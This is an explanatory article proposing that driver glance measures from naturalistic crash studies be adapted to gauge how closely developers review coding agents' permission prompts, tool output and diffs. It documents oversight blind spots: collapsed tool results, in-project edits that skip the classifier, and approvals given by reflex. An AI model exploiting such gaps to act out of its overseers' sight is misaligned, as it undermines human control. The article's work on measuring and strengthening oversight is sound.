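# Measuring how closely people review AI agents' work, with driver glance research as the model

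## What people review when an agent works, and what counts as attention

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to do programming work over many steps, such as reading and editing files, running commands and reporting back. Users supervise these agents largely by approving their requests. An approval looks the same in a log whether the person studied the request or just pressed a key to dismiss it. Driving researchers faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed, because a driver can face the road without looking at it. They measure where drivers look and for how long, and similar measures might show how closely people review an agent's work.

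### A session with an agent

Suppose a web shop sends every password-reset email twice, and a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the fault, using its planning mode. The agent reads the mail code and writes a plan to send the message from a background queue, delete the old call and add a test. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in an ordinary session the agent cannot edit the source files until the developer approves the plan. The developer can also ask the agent for more planning or rewrite the plan in a text editor.

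Suppose the developer approves and chooses to check each edit by hand. The agent then issues permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve or deny one action before the agent takes it. It waits for a decision before changing a file, before running the tests, and before running a command that clears stale jobs out of the queue's database.

Tool output is whatever a command, test or search returns to the agent, such as "41 passed, 1 skipped". The agent reads it and continues without waiting for the developer, who may never see the skipped test because Claude Code can show tool results in collapsed form. Anthropic tells users to click a collapsed result to see the full output. An optional focus view reduces the tool work to a one-line summary with counts of the lines changed (Anthropic, 2026).

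The last object is the diff, which shows the lines a proposed code change adds, removes or alters. In this session the developer sees one edit per prompt, and the agent waits each time. With automatic edits, the changes would already be in the project's files by the time anyone opened the diff. A developer may also submit the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before they merge it. The merge then waits for the review, even if the agent has gone on to other work.

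How often the agent stops for approval depends mostly on a setting. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default still required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. In that mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates as risky. A person still gets approval requests in some cases, such as after the classifier blocks three actions in a row. Edits inside the project folder skip even the classifier because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people can review them later through version control, which stores each change to the code. A person therefore checks those edits only if they read the diff.

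Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset in which Codex freely edits files and runs commands in the working folder, but asks before it edits anything outside that folder or runs a command that needs the network. Raw approval counts therefore can't be compared across tools, since a developer who answered four prompts in a day may have supervised as much work as one who answered two hundred.

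People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. The command that clears the queue changes a database, for example, but that change doesn't appear in the diff. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both kinds of review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The answers are self-reported, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who are careful in one kind of review are careful in all of them. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands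 and reading secret files.

People also rely on one object instead of reviewing another. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may hold less well for agents that run for hours. In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. It is unclear from that answer how much of the output they watched, so the two findings may differ less than they appear to.

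### Rubber stamps and careful reviews

An approval is a rubber stamp if the person didn't examine the content enough to judge it. A review is careful if they did, whatever they decide. Most of what agents ask to do is harmless, so careful reviewers should usually approve it, and careless reviewers who approve the same requests are right by luck.

Developers can approve the database command after different kinds of review. One developer reads it, sees that it points at a test database on her own laptop, and approves within two seconds. Another approves within two seconds without reading a word. The outcome and the log entry are the same. If the address had pointed at the live database, the second developer would have approved the command in the same way and lost the shop's pending orders. A third developer reads the live address attentively, does not recognise it, and approves too. He is not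 a rubber stamp in the ordinary sense, but whether he examined the command "enough to judge it" is debatable, since a person who cannot tell what an address refers to should have looked it up.

How much review is enough therefore depends on the item and on what the reviewer already knows. A test command that the developer has run a thousand times needs only one look, so a quick decision is weak evidence of carelessness. If a prompt reads only `python cleanup.py`, a long decision is weak evidence of care, because what matters is inside the file and the developer can't review it by looking at the prompt.

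This is also why approval rates alone are weak evidence of how closely people review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many of them click by reflex. But it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and careful reviewers would approve nearly all of those too. Denials are also weak evidence, because someone can refuse a command for looking long and unfamiliar without reviewing it.

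### What an eye tracker records

The eye sees detail only in a small patch at the centre of view. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) puts that patch at about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, which covers a few lines of code on a monitor at that distance. Anyone reading a long diff has to move their eyes down it, and an eye tracker can record those movements. The most common kind shines infrared light at the eye and compares the reflection on the cornea with the centre of the pupil. The person first looks at known points on the screen so that the system can learn to convert that comparison into a screen position.

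Researchers then sort the raw gaze positions into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one point, during which the person takes in detail. A saccade is the rapid movement between two fixations. The boundary is partly a convention, so the same recording can yield somewhat different fixations depending on the method. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, define a fixation as a stay of more than 200 milliseconds. Grabinger and colleagues describe two families of algorithm, one that detects clusters of nearby gaze points and one that detects moments when the eye moves slowly.

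To determine what someone looked at, researchers divide the screen into regions called areas of interest and analyse each one separately. In code, these can be single words, lines or whole functions. Khojah and colleagues marked seven areas in four Python files of roughly 77 lines each, and the areas ranged from two lines to more than twenty. For a permission prompt, sensible areas might be the command, the agent's explanation of it and the approve button, so that researchers can tell when a person looked only at the button.

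Dwell time is the total time a person spends on an item. An eye tracker measures it by adding up the time the eyes spend in that item's area. Driving research mostly measures glances. A glance is a continuous period in which the eyes stay on one region, such as the road ahead or a phone, and it can include many fixations. Two reviewers may each spend sixty seconds on a diff, one in a single glance and the other in twenty short glances between chat messages. Their dwell times are equal, so the difference shows up only in a record of their glances.

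Without an eye tracker, researchers estimate dwell time from how long the item was open and active on the screen. This estimate and the gaze measurement are both called dwell time, but they can differ greatly. If a reviewer leaves a diff open for four minutes while reading something on a second monitor, the estimate is four minutes, though the reviewer may not have looked at the diff at all.

Saccades are also informative, but they are harder to interpret. Khojah and colleagues use saccade length as a proxy for thoroughness, taking short saccades as a sign of detailed inspection and long ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. In code, however, a long saccade can also be part of careful review, such as when a reviewer jumps forty lines up to check what a function returns.

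### On screen, looked at, understood, caught

If the queue-clearing command described earlier contained the address of the live database, four different things could be true when the developer answered the prompt: the address was on the screen, the developer looked at it, the developer understood that it meant the live database, and the developer refused the command. People often infer the last from the first, but each can be true without the next.

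A log can establish at most the first level, that something was on the screen. According to Anthropic, the record Claude Code writes for each permission decision contains the time, the tool's name, the verdict and the source of the verdict, such as a configuration rule or the user. OpenAI lists much the same for Codex. The source matters because a request that a rule approved may never have been shown to anyone. If a person approved it, the prompt was on the screen, and anything beyond that is an inference. For tool output, even the first level is uncertain, because the log records that a result came back but not whether anyone expanded it. Often no such record exists. Codex exports these events only if someone turns the export on, and only 41 of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

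An eye tracker can measure the second level. Khojah and colleagues go slightly further and take a fixation to show that the person is actively processing the content. That is a fair working assumption for a large set of readings but a poor one for any single command, because a tired reviewer can look straight at a command without registering it. In their own experiment, they put faults into the files to make the task realistic, but they told the 32 participants that nobody would assess their performance and did not score which faults each person found. They could therefore show that people looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but not whether looking longer helped them find any faults.

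To measure the third level, a researcher can ask right after the decision which database the command would change. Someone who approved the command without understanding it will often be unable to say. But people read more attentively when they expect a question, so asking after every prompt would overstate how attentive they normally are. A later task can test understanding less obtrusively. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents improved people's completion of a first task but reduced their comprehension of the code. Most of the early advantage disappeared when people had to extend the work without the agent, a problem that the finished code from the first task would not have revealed.

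The fourth level needs a case in which the right answer is known. A planted item is a known fault or dangerous request that someone inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic did this with paid testers, swapping one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command and recording whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no harm. The catch rate is the share of planted items that reviewers block. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items they block, because a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. An approval alone also doesn't show why a tester failed to block the command. The tester may not have looked at it, may have looked but not understood it, or may have understood it and assumed that nothing in a test could do damage.

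Developers worry about missing problems in code they have reviewed. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents that adjusts how often they check in, 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. About half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues asked said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. These developers say they do look at the code. If they are right, gaze measures can identify people who never examined the code but will still miss many of the failures.

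### Why driving is a candidate model

A driver, like the developer in the example, supervises a process that continues while they look away. The car keeps moving while the driver looks at a phone, and an agent in auto mode keeps running commands while its user answers email. Driving researchers could also test their measures against a real harm by comparing where drivers looked with who went on to crash, so the case against long glances away from the road rests on evidence. But a driver needs little time to interpret a car braking ahead, while a developer may need ten minutes to understand an unfamiliar function, so measuring only where people look may be much less useful for reviewing code changes than for driving.

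## How driving studies tied glances to crash risk

Most of the evidence linking glances to crashes comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' cars and record ordinary driving for months. When a volunteer crashes, the recording shows where that person looked in the seconds before. Investigators who arrive after a crash have to infer this. Simulators can record gaze too, but they can't measure the risk of a real crash.

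### Recording and coding the glances

Two American studies supplied most of the data. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, 241 drivers covered nearly two million miles and had 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which the driver narrowly avoided a collision (Virginia Tech, 2006). The other study, SHRP 2, was named after the highway research programme that ran it and followed more than 3,000 volunteers in six states over three years. Cameras filmed the road and the driver's face and hands, while other instruments recorded speed, braking and radar readings of the traffic ahead.

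Researchers first search the recordings for crashes and near-crashes. In SHRP 2, they used sudden changes in the car's motion, automatic crash alerts, a button that drivers could press after an incident, and reports from the study sites to find these events. They cut a short clip around each event, then cut similar clips from driving in which nothing went wrong to serve as a baseline.

Trained coders then mark where the driver is looking in each frame of the face video. The SHRP 2 video has 15 frames a second, and coders chose from 21 categories such as the road ahead, the rear-view mirror and a phone, as Han, Guo and Klauer explain in *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (2023). The work is slow, but an early attempt to automate it failed. According to the National Academies' *Initial Analyses from the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (2013), the head-tracking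 software often lost the driver's head, and the readings it did give were often wrong.

Researchers also differ on which glances count as "off the road". Han and colleagues counted glances at the mirrors and instrument cluster as on the road. Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, counted only glances at the path straight ahead. A one-second mirror check therefore adds a second to a driver's time looking off the road only in the second analysis, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

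### Working out an odds ratio

Researchers usually report the link between glances and crashes as an odds ratio. Suppose they have 120 clips of crashes and near-crashes and 1,050 baseline clips, and they sort them by whether the driver took a glance of more than two seconds away from the road. These numbers are invented:

| | Crash or near-crash | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Glance away of more than 2 seconds | 20 | 50 |
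| No glance that long | 100 | 1,000 |

Among the crashes and near-crashes, the odds of a long glance are 20 to 100, or 0.2. In the baseline, they are 50 to 1,000, or 0.05. The odds ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.05, which is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that long glances were equally common in both groups.

The table can't give the chance of a crash, because the researchers chose how many baseline clips to include. The odds ratio doesn't depend on that choice. Doubling the number of baseline clips would give about 100 with a long glance and 2,000 without, and the ratio would still be 4. Because crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 4 also means the risk is roughly four times as high with a long glance, provided the baseline clips are typical of ordinary driving.

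Small counts make an odds ratio imprecise. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/20 + 1/50 + 1/100 + 1/1,000, or about 0.28, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.3 to 7.0. More than half of the sum under the square root comes from the cell with 20 clips, so another thousand baseline clips would narrow the interval less than a few more crashes that involved long glances.

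The choice of baseline also affects the estimated risk. Random clips can come from any driver, while matched clips come from the drivers who crashed or nearly crashed, in similar conditions. Matching removes some differences between people and roads. Victor and colleagues found that drivers in the matched clips looked away from the road more, and looked at a phone more often, than drivers in the random clips. Someone who compared crashes only with random clips could therefore mistake a difference between drivers for an effect of the glance.

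Drivers tend to look away when they expect nothing to happen, so even with matching, the observed risk of a long glance may be lower than it would be if they looked away at random moments.

Researchers often combine crashes with near-crashes because crashes are rare. Near-crashes then dominate the combined result, although the results for crashes alone can be very different. Victor and colleagues measured the share of a six-second window that drivers spent looking away, and found an odds ratio of 13.2 for crashes, 2.8 for near-crashes and 3.6 for both together.

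### Five ways to measure glances

Once coders have marked every glance, researchers can summarise the same clip in several ways. Suppose two drivers each use a phone during a 12-second clip and otherwise look straight ahead. Driver A looks at the phone three times, for 0.8, 1.0 and 3.0 seconds, and driver B looks at it six times, for 0.8 seconds each.

| Measure | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
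| Longest single glance off the road | 3.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Total eyes-off-road time in the window | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Mean off-road glance | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Share of long glances (more than 2 s) | 1 in 3 | none |
| Percent road centre | 60% | 60% |

Percent road centre is the share of time the driver spends looking at the middle of the road ahead. The two drivers appear equally attentive on this measure and on total time, but driver A went three seconds without seeing the road, while driver B never went a full second. The comparison also depends on the time window the researchers analyse. If they kept only the last six seconds of the clip and driver A's long glance away came before that, driver A could appear more careful than driver B.

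### Two seconds in total, or in one glance

The best-known result comes from the 100-Car data. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) found that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds within a six-second window at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with baseline driving. People sometimes quote the result as if it were about one long glance, but three 0.8-second looks at a phone within that window also pass the threshold.

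Klauer and colleagues also found that brief glances to scan the surroundings lowered the risk, presumably because drivers who watch only the road ahead miss what is happening beside and behind them.

Victor and colleagues later repeated the analysis with SHRP 2 data, but only for rear-end events, in which the volunteer's car hit or nearly hit the vehicle in front. With matched baselines, the odds ratio for looking away for more than two seconds in total was 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6), compared with 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) in a matched analysis of the 100-Car data. Shorter totals didn't significantly raise the risk, but the sample was small enough that the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

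In *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* (2012), Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan compared 24 algorithms on the 100-Car data to find which feature of a driver's glances best predicts a crash. The algorithms combined the duration of the current glance, the driver's earlier glances and where the driver looked in different ways. According to the National Academies' summary, the duration of the current glance away from the road predicted crashes and near-crashes best. Earlier glances and glance location also predicted risk, but adding them to the duration of the current glance didn't improve the estimate.

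### The last seconds before a crash

Victor and colleagues had far better recordings than the 100-Car researchers, but few crashes. The SHRP 2 data file was only 20% to 30% complete when they requested their data. Four drivers made up 9% of their crash group, which means the group had about 45 crashes.

The best single predictor was the share of time the driver looked off the path between three seconds and one second before the crash. For near-crashes, the researchers counted back from the moment when the two vehicles came closest in time to colliding. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 5.9 times as high for drivers who looked away for the full two seconds as for drivers who looked ahead throughout. Victor and colleagues describe this measure as the reverse of percent road centre, since it counts time off the path instead of on it. Adding the time spent looking away in earlier windows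 to this measure didn't noticeably improve the prediction.

The final second mattered much less because most drivers had looked back at the road by then, many of them too late to avoid the crash.

Victor and colleagues also tested the mean length of off-path glances and a measure of the driver's uncertainty, both over 12 seconds. The uncertainty measure comes from a model that Senders and colleagues published in 1967, in which uncertainty about the traffic rises towards 1 while the driver looks away and falls towards 0 when the driver looks back. In a simple version, if uncertainty starts at u, after t seconds of looking away it becomes 1 − (1 − u)e^(−t/2), and after t seconds of looking at the road it becomes ue^(−t/2). The 2 is an invented constant that sets how fast uncertainty changes.

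A driver who starts at zero and looks away for two seconds reaches 0.63. Looking at the road for half a second lowers that only to 0.49, and a one-second glance away then raises it to 0.69. After a long look at the road, the same glance would have raised it only to 0.39. The model therefore accounts for recovery between glances, which total time off the road does not.

AttenD, Kircher and Ahlström's algorithm for detecting driver distraction in real time, keeps a similar running score. The driver starts with a two-second buffer, which drains while they look away from the road and refills once they look back. When they glance at the mirrors or speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after about a second. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

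Victor and colleagues compared combinations of measures using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra variable. Lower is better, and a gap of less than 2 hardly matters. The share of the two critical seconds spent looking off the path scored 320.4 on its own. Adding mean glance length and mean uncertainty lowered the score to 317.1, a real but modest improvement. (A table in their report lists maximum glance length instead of the mean, but the text and conclusions refer to the mean.) Mean uncertainty alone scored much worse, at 345.9.

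The uncertainty measure might do better with tuning, because the researchers chose plausible values for its constants rather than fitting them to the crashes. So glance history may matter somewhat more than the comparison of 24 algorithms suggests, but in both analyses it added little beyond what the driver was doing at the critical moment.

### Why timing matters more than totals

A glance away from the road does no harm if nothing changes during it. In the typical rear-end crash that Victor and colleagues describe, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and looked back too late to avoid a collision. Often the driver couldn't see a queue building up in front of that car, so looking away seemed safe.

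The danger of a glance away from the road depends on how long it lasts and how fast the situation changes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind looks away just as the car ahead brakes. If the car ahead slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second, a 2.5-second glance leaves a gap of nearly 14 metres. If it slows by 6 metres per second every second, a 1.5-second glance leaves about 13 metres, and the gap is closing almost twice as fast as in the first case. A 2.5-second glance during the harder braking would leave just over one metre.

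Most of the crashes that Victor and colleagues studied involved glances shorter than two seconds. A long glance is riskier than a short one, but drivers take so many more short glances that these coincide with sudden braking more often. A system that stopped every glance of more than two seconds would therefore fail to prevent most of these crashes.

The total time a driver spends looking away from the road also matters. Someone who looks at a phone for half of a journey is more likely to be looking away when the car ahead brakes. Total time measures how often the driver is exposed to that danger, but a particular glance ends in a crash because of when it happens.

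Researchers can find the period from three seconds to one second before a crash only because they already know when the crash happened. A warning system in a moving car doesn't have that information, so it has to rely on the length of the current glance, perhaps combined with the distance to the car ahead. Drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than two seconds behind the car ahead when their last glance began. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance automatically, could therefore prevent some of these crashes even if drivers looked away just as often.

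### Roads and intersections

The same glance may be riskier on a busy street than on a motorway. Han and colleagues used SHRP 2 data to compare controlled-access roads (in practice, highways without traffic signals) with all other roads. In each clip, they measured the driver's longest glance off the road within a six-second window. They then compared clips where that glance lasted two to three seconds with clips where it lasted less than two. The crashes below exclude minor tyre strikes, and the last three rows cover only roads without controlled access.

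| Where the driver was | Crashes with a 2–3 s glance | Baseline clips with a 2–3 s glance | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-access roads | 2 | 46 | 2.5 (0.6 to 10.6) |
| All other roads | 51 | 126 | 7.2 (5.1 to 10.0) |
| Straight stretch, no intersection | 2 | 44 | 2.7 (0.7 to 11.5) |
| Straight through an intersection | 4 | 30 | 4.9 (1.7 to 14.1) |
| Turning at an intersection | 6 | 1 | 22.7 (2.7 to 191.2) |

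The estimate for all other roads is well supported, and it rises to 18.7 for glances of three to four seconds. The other estimates in the table are much weaker. The one for turning depends on a single baseline clip, and a second clip would have roughly halved it. Han and colleagues report an even larger ratio, 54.7, for glances of three to four seconds while driving straight through an intersection, but it comes from only three crashes and two baseline clips. They conclude that looking away is riskiest during a turn. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap too much for these counts to establish the ranking.

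Drivers seem to know that a turn is a bad time to look away. Only 0.3% of baseline clips of turns included a glance of more than two seconds, compared with about 1% of baseline clips of straight driving.

Han and colleagues also found higher odds ratios for the longest single glance than for total time spent looking away from the road, and recommend the longest single glance as the better indicator. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a single two-second glance is rarer and more extreme than two seconds spread over several glances. Still, their recommendation agrees with the result from the 24 algorithms.

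Their purpose was to help set the timers in driver-assistance systems that alert drivers who look away too long. A short timer catches more dangerous glances but also interrupts people who are driving safely. In ordinary driving, a limit of 1.4 seconds would trigger about one alert a minute, 2.7 seconds one every 11 minutes, and 3.7 seconds one every 40 minutes. Han and colleagues suggest 2.7 and 3.7 seconds as possible settings because the risk at intersections rose more steeply beyond them. The data include so few long glances that the points where the risk steepens are uncertain, and the researchers call for road tests before anyone relies on them.

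### The two-second and twelve-second limits

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2013) used findings like these to set voluntary guidelines for the screens and controls that manufacturers build into cars. This first set of guidelines doesn't cover phones. The guidelines recommend that drivers be able to complete any task on a built-in device with glances of two seconds or less and no more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. They also recommend that cars block tasks that exceed either limit while someone is driving.

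Manufacturers can test a task in a driving simulator or with an occlusion test. In the simulator, they measure how long people look away from the road while doing the task. In the occlusion test, they repeatedly block the person's view of the device, so the person must complete the task in 1.5-second glances totaling no more than 12 seconds. The occlusion test needs no eye tracking, and it also shows whether people can resume the task after an interruption. NHTSA wants drivers to be able to interrupt any task at any time and to set its pace themselves.

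NHTSA also considered measures of driving performance, such as how well drivers stay in their lane. It rejected them because, unlike time with the eyes off the road, none had an established link to crash risk.

The two-second limit has a sound basis because long single glances are clearly associated with higher risk, even though most of the rear-end crashes involved shorter glances. The 12-second total has less direct support. Victor and colleagues couldn't test it properly because their clips were only 12 seconds long, and within those clips, looking away from the road earlier on added nothing to the risk from the last few seconds. The best argument for the 12-second limit is that a longer task gives the traffic more time to change while the driver is looking away.

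### Eyes on the road without attention

All these measures rely on a camera that records where the driver's eyes point, so they can miss a driver who looks at brake lights without taking them in. NHTSA calls this kind of inattention cognitive distraction, meaning the driver's mind is on something other than driving.

Four of the drivers who crashed in the SHRP 2 sample, or 9%, had looked straight ahead for the full 12 seconds before the crash. The share in the matched baseline clips was only slightly higher, at 12%. Constant watching was therefore rare in both groups, and it didn't guarantee safety. The video can't show what went wrong in those four cases. The drivers may have been thinking about something else, but Victor and colleagues point out that others who were looking ahead may have followed too closely, expected the car in front to keep moving, or braked badly.

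Phone use also suggests that glances don't fully explain crash risk. Texting raised the odds of a crash or near-crash to 5.6 times the baseline, and a model that included both texting and glances predicted these events better than one with glances alone. The researchers suspect that mental load is part of the reason. But coders had recorded phone use for only part of each clip, so the researchers had to use one of their weaker glance measures for this comparison. A better measure might have accounted for the whole effect of texting.

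Talking on the phone, by contrast, was associated with lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.1, and none of the drivers who crashed was in a phone conversation at the time. Drivers who were talking looked away from the path ahead about as much as other drivers, but mostly at mirrors and other traffic instead of objects inside the car. Victor and colleagues think this may explain the lower risk, since drivers who are checking traffic are less likely to look away at the wrong moment. They also warn that the result may apply only to rear-end crashes. A car that suddenly looms ahead can trigger braking almost automatically, but at a red light the driver has to notice the light and decide to stop. Someone absorbed in a conversation may look at the light and drive through it.

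## Which glance measures carry over to reviewing an agent

No published study appears to apply driving's glance measures to the review of a software agent's work, though some work comes close. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, describes a scale by Dan Shapiro that adapts the levels of driving automation to AI-assisted programming. Several of its levels specify how much of the code the person reviews, such as every line, but the scale doesn't measure where the person looks. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) measured glances at an AI assistant's screen in a car, but as a distraction from driving. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) models the visual attention of people who monitor delivery drones, so that software can help them notice what matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*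 (2026) argues more generally that researchers can measure the quality of oversight from people's behaviour.

The mapping below is therefore a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether its measures predict harm.

### The proposed measures

An unobserved interval is a period in which the agent acts and the reviewer looks at none of its work. Coverage is the share of the changed lines, or of the agent's actions, that the reviewer looks at.

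| Driving measure | Counterpart in agent review | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest glance off the road | Longest unobserved interval | Longest gap between two looks at the agent's work while it acts, in minutes and in actions taken | Times of the agent's actions and of the person's looks | The same gap can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the agent may do |
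| Total eyes-off-road time | Share of actions never viewed | Actions never viewed ÷ all actions | A record of which requests and results the person viewed | Reading a file counts as much as deleting a database |
| Total eyes-off-road time, applied to code | Share of changed lines never viewed (1 − coverage) | Changed lines never viewed ÷ all changed lines | Gaze or scrolling records for each line | A line can be viewed without being understood |
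| Percent road centre | Share of review time on high-risk regions | Dwell time on those regions ÷ dwell time on the whole diff | Dwell time by region, and a ranking made before the review | A poor ranking rewards looking in the wrong place |
| Timing of the glance | Whether the person viewed the faulty action before it took effect | Yes if the first view came before the effect, otherwise no | A known fault and the time it took effect | Nobody can calculate it until someone finds the fault |

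An agent can record the time of every action, but it is harder to record what the reviewer looks at. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer views and for how long. The prototype stores each visit with the text on the screen at the time, so researchers can work out coverage even if the file later changes. Albarazi and colleagues caution that a visit shows exposure, not understanding, and they have yet to evaluate how accurately the tool identifies single lines during normal reading. If its estimates are off by more than the height of a line, it will record lines the reviewer skipped as viewed. Until someone tests this, coverage by function or block is safer than coverage by line.

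Browser records are cheaper, but they miss a lot. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the equivalent of eyes-off-road time for people using agents. They gave 16 people web-prototyping or video-making tasks and logged what each person did while the agent worked. With the ordinary interface, people left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs. With Sidecar, an assistant shown beside the agent's chat that suggested things to consider, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs.

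The tab log does not show that Sidecar made people watch the agent more closely. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, but the log counted time spent looking at Sidecar as time on the agent's tab. One participant using the ordinary interface picked up a phone while staying on the tab. A tab log records this as watching, though a driving researcher with a camera would have coded it as a glance off the road.

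### Why actions matter as well as minutes

In driving, time is a reasonable measure of exposure because traffic can change at any moment. With an agent, the amount that happens per minute varies much more. It might spend twenty minutes waiting for one test suite to finish, or run thirty commands in the same time.

Suppose each action independently has the same small chance, p, of doing harm. The chance that an interval of n actions contains at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, that is about 5% for ten actions and 14% for 31. Real actions aren't equally risky, so a better version would give each type of action its own p, high for commands that delete data and near zero for commands that only read files.

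Long unobserved intervals are probably common. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), however, cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These findings are compatible because someone can ignore an agent throughout a short run.

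Some people also supervise several agents at once, which has no parallel in driving. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, found that the median OpenAI employee had the agent running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of running time a day. Someone who watched one agent for eight hours straight would see about 11% of that. A limit on total unobserved time would flag these users every day, however carefully they reviewed the results.

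### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A driver watches one continuous scene. After looking away, the driver sees the road as it is now and can't recover what happened in between, but usually doesn't need to. A reviewer looks at separate items, such as commands, test results and blocks of code, and can still read most of them an hour later. Catching up takes time, though, because a reviewer who returns to thirty actions has to go through them one by one.

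Whether a late review is good enough depends on when each of the agent's actions takes effect. An edit on a separate copy of the code doesn't affect customers until someone merges and releases it, so a review at the end can still catch a fault. A command that deletes customer records takes effect at once, so a review at the end is too late to prevent the deletion.

A permission prompt changes the situation further, because the agent stops and waits. Someone who leaves a prompt open over lunch delays the work but adds no danger, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver looks away. The clock for an unobserved interval should therefore stop while the agent waits for an answer. By this measure, an agent that asks before every command produces almost no unobserved intervals, even if its user approves every prompt without reading it. The measure is more useful in auto mode, where the agent keeps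 going.

Long looks are also harder to interpret in review than in driving. Driving researchers worry about long glances away from the road, but dwell time in review measures looks at the item itself. A long dwell time may mean that the reviewer is careful, is confused, or has stepped away with the diff open.

In an experiment with 36 people and a coding agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) planted faults that passed the visible checks. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the fix, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked before noticing the fault. They also spent 62% of the time not typing in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others. A rule that treated not typing as a sign of absence would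 have penalised the better reviews. Dissanayake and colleagues also found large differences between people in their sensor data, and suggest that one threshold for everyone may not work.

The two-second glance limit has no direct equivalent for reviewing an agent. It makes sense for driving because cars brake and close gaps at broadly similar rates, but an agent can drop a database table in its first second unobserved, or read documentation for forty minutes and change nothing.

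A better starting point comes from robotics, where Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work without human attention before its performance drops too far. A team could estimate neglect time for its own agent and task, then compare it with how long people actually look away. Looking away for 22 minutes would be unremarkable with an agent that usually works well for two hours, but worrying with one that usually goes wrong after ten minutes. Average neglect time would still be a poor guide to rare disasters, because an agent that works well for two hours on average can delete the wrong folder in its first minute.

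The best protection may be a safety margin rather than closer watching. The National Academies report on rear-end crashes concludes that a glance off the road is perfectly safe only if the driver has left enough margin for a sudden change. For an agent, the margin might be a backup, a sandbox or a rule that blocks access to the live database. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who described configuring agents in advance as part of overseeing them. None of the measures in the table counts these precautions, so they could rank a developer with a well-protected setup below one who watches an agent that has access to everything.

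### What plays the part of the road ahead

Percent road centre depends on knowing where the person ought to be looking. That is mostly obvious for a driver, but for a reviewer there are several candidates, and someone has to choose one.

Time spent watching an agent's live output is weak evidence of review. Ten of the 12 daily users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched it, and one stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But the output is dense, and people mostly described it as impossible to follow. One regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

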